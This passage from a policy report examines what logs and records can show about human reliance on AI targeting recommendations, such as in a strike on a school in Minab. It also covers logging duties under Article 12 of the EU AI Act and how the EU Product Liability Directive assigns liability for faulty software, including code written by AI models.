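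The log still couldn't show how far a person relied on the system. Suppose the system recommends two sites at 9:00, and two officers each approve one at 9:10. One officer spent the ten minutes studying new satellite images on another computer and would have approved the site without the recommendation. The other trusted the system. If the log covers only the targeting platform, their entries look the same. Logging every image they opened would help, but it wouldn't show what either would have decided without the recommendation, which determines how far they relied on it.

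The pace of the strikes also doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. The military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, but many people worked at the same time, and Centcom, the command in charge, had reviewed targets before the operation began. A log of when each target was recommended and approved would be better evidence. An approval five seconds after the recommendation would leave no time for a real check, though a gap of an hour wouldn't prove that one took place.

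The military could run an exercise to measure how much officers rely on the system's recommendations. It could show the recommendations to some officers and withhold them from others, or include sites that officers should obviously reject. Their decisions would indicate how strong their automation bias is, which GZERO Media describes as the tendency to trust a fast, confident system over a slower, sceptical person. That would be evidence about officers in general, but not about the person who approved the Minab strike.

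For a single decision, investigators also have to ask the people involved. The Pentagon's investigators interviewed service members who took part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Their answers may be the only direct evidence of what they thought, but the service members may misremember or have reasons to protect themselves. Investigators can check parts of these accounts against logs. The Office of Senator Kaine (2026) released a letter that asks for another kind of evidence, namely what formal procedures the department has for recording analysts' concerns and reviewing a target after someone raises one.

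### Logs under Article 12 of the EU AI Act

The EU will require logs for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Under Article 12 of the AI Act, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use.

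This duty doesn't apply yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the current start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready.

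The appliedAI Institute points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to log. Article 12 does set a minimum list, but only for high-risk systems that identify people remotely from physical features, such as their faces. Those logs must cover when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The last item comes closest to a record of human approval, but it shows only who checked a match, not how carefully.

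Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. If an investigator discovers a fault a year later, the provider may have lawfully deleted the logs.

Article 12 will therefore help more with tracing decisions than with tracing code, because it covers what a high-risk system does when it runs, not which model helped to write it. If a coding agent wrote a hiring system, Article 12 would require the hiring system to log its operation, but wouldn't require the developer to save the agent's session. The Act also excludes AI used only for military purposes, so it wouldn't require logs from a system like Maven.

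### Compensation without naming the model

European law is about to make it less important who or what wrote the faulty code when an injured customer seeks compensation. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) notes that the directive expressly covers software and AI and extends liability to updates.

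Liability under the directive is strict, so a claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If a faulty home heating controller causes a fire that injures its owner, she has to prove that the controller was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test is the same whether an engineer or a model wrote the faulty code, and the manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that a model wrote it. The manufacturer is responsible for the code much as a kernel developer is responsible for a patch they sign for, but the directive gives injured people a right to compensation.

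The owner may not know enough about the software to prove her case. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, which could include test results, fault reports and contribution records. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses to comply, the court presumes that the controller was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the owner shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

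Disclosure covers only evidence the manufacturer has, so it can't recover a session log that nobody saved. As with the "reasonable inquiry" in US defence contracts, a company with few records may have less to hand over. But poor records are less of an advantage here, because the owner can win without identifying the model. Poor records can also weaken the manufacturer's defence, for example if it tries to prove that the defect appeared only after the sale and came from something outside its control.

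The directive protects people, not companies, and covers only death, injury, and damage to property or data. It excludes property used only for business and data used for professional purposes. A shop that loses sales during an Amazon outage, or a firm whose invoicing program deletes its accounts, would have to rely on its contract or on other national law. Open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a manufacturer that builds it into a commercial product can still be liable for that product.

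### Recovering the money from a supplier

If the heating company bought its control software from another firm, both may be liable to the injured owner, and she can claim the full amount from either. Whichever company pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law. To recover money from the supplier, the heating company has to trace the fault to the supplier's software, which it can do with an SBOM, version numbers and the purchase contract. It doesn't need to know whether the supplier's staff or a model wrote that software.

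Authorship matters if the software supplier wants to recover its loss from the model's developer. The supplier would have to show that the model produced the faulty lines and that nobody introduced the fault later. A signed record made when the code was contributed, with a content hash and the exact model version, would be much better evidence of both than a commit label or a classifier's estimate.

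Even with perfect records, it's unclear whether the model's developer would be liable. The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable, but it doesn't specifically address code that a model writes at a customer's request. A court could treat the code as a component supplied by the developer, or as the customer's own work made with a tool. The contract between them may also limit what the customer can recover. If a small company's software is used as a component, the manufacturer using it can agree in advance not to seek recourse from that company.

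Claims can also be made years after the work is done. An injured person normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and the right to compensation generally ends ten years after the product went on the market. By the time a claim arrives, the supplier may have deleted the records of the coding sessions it would need as evidence against the model's developer.
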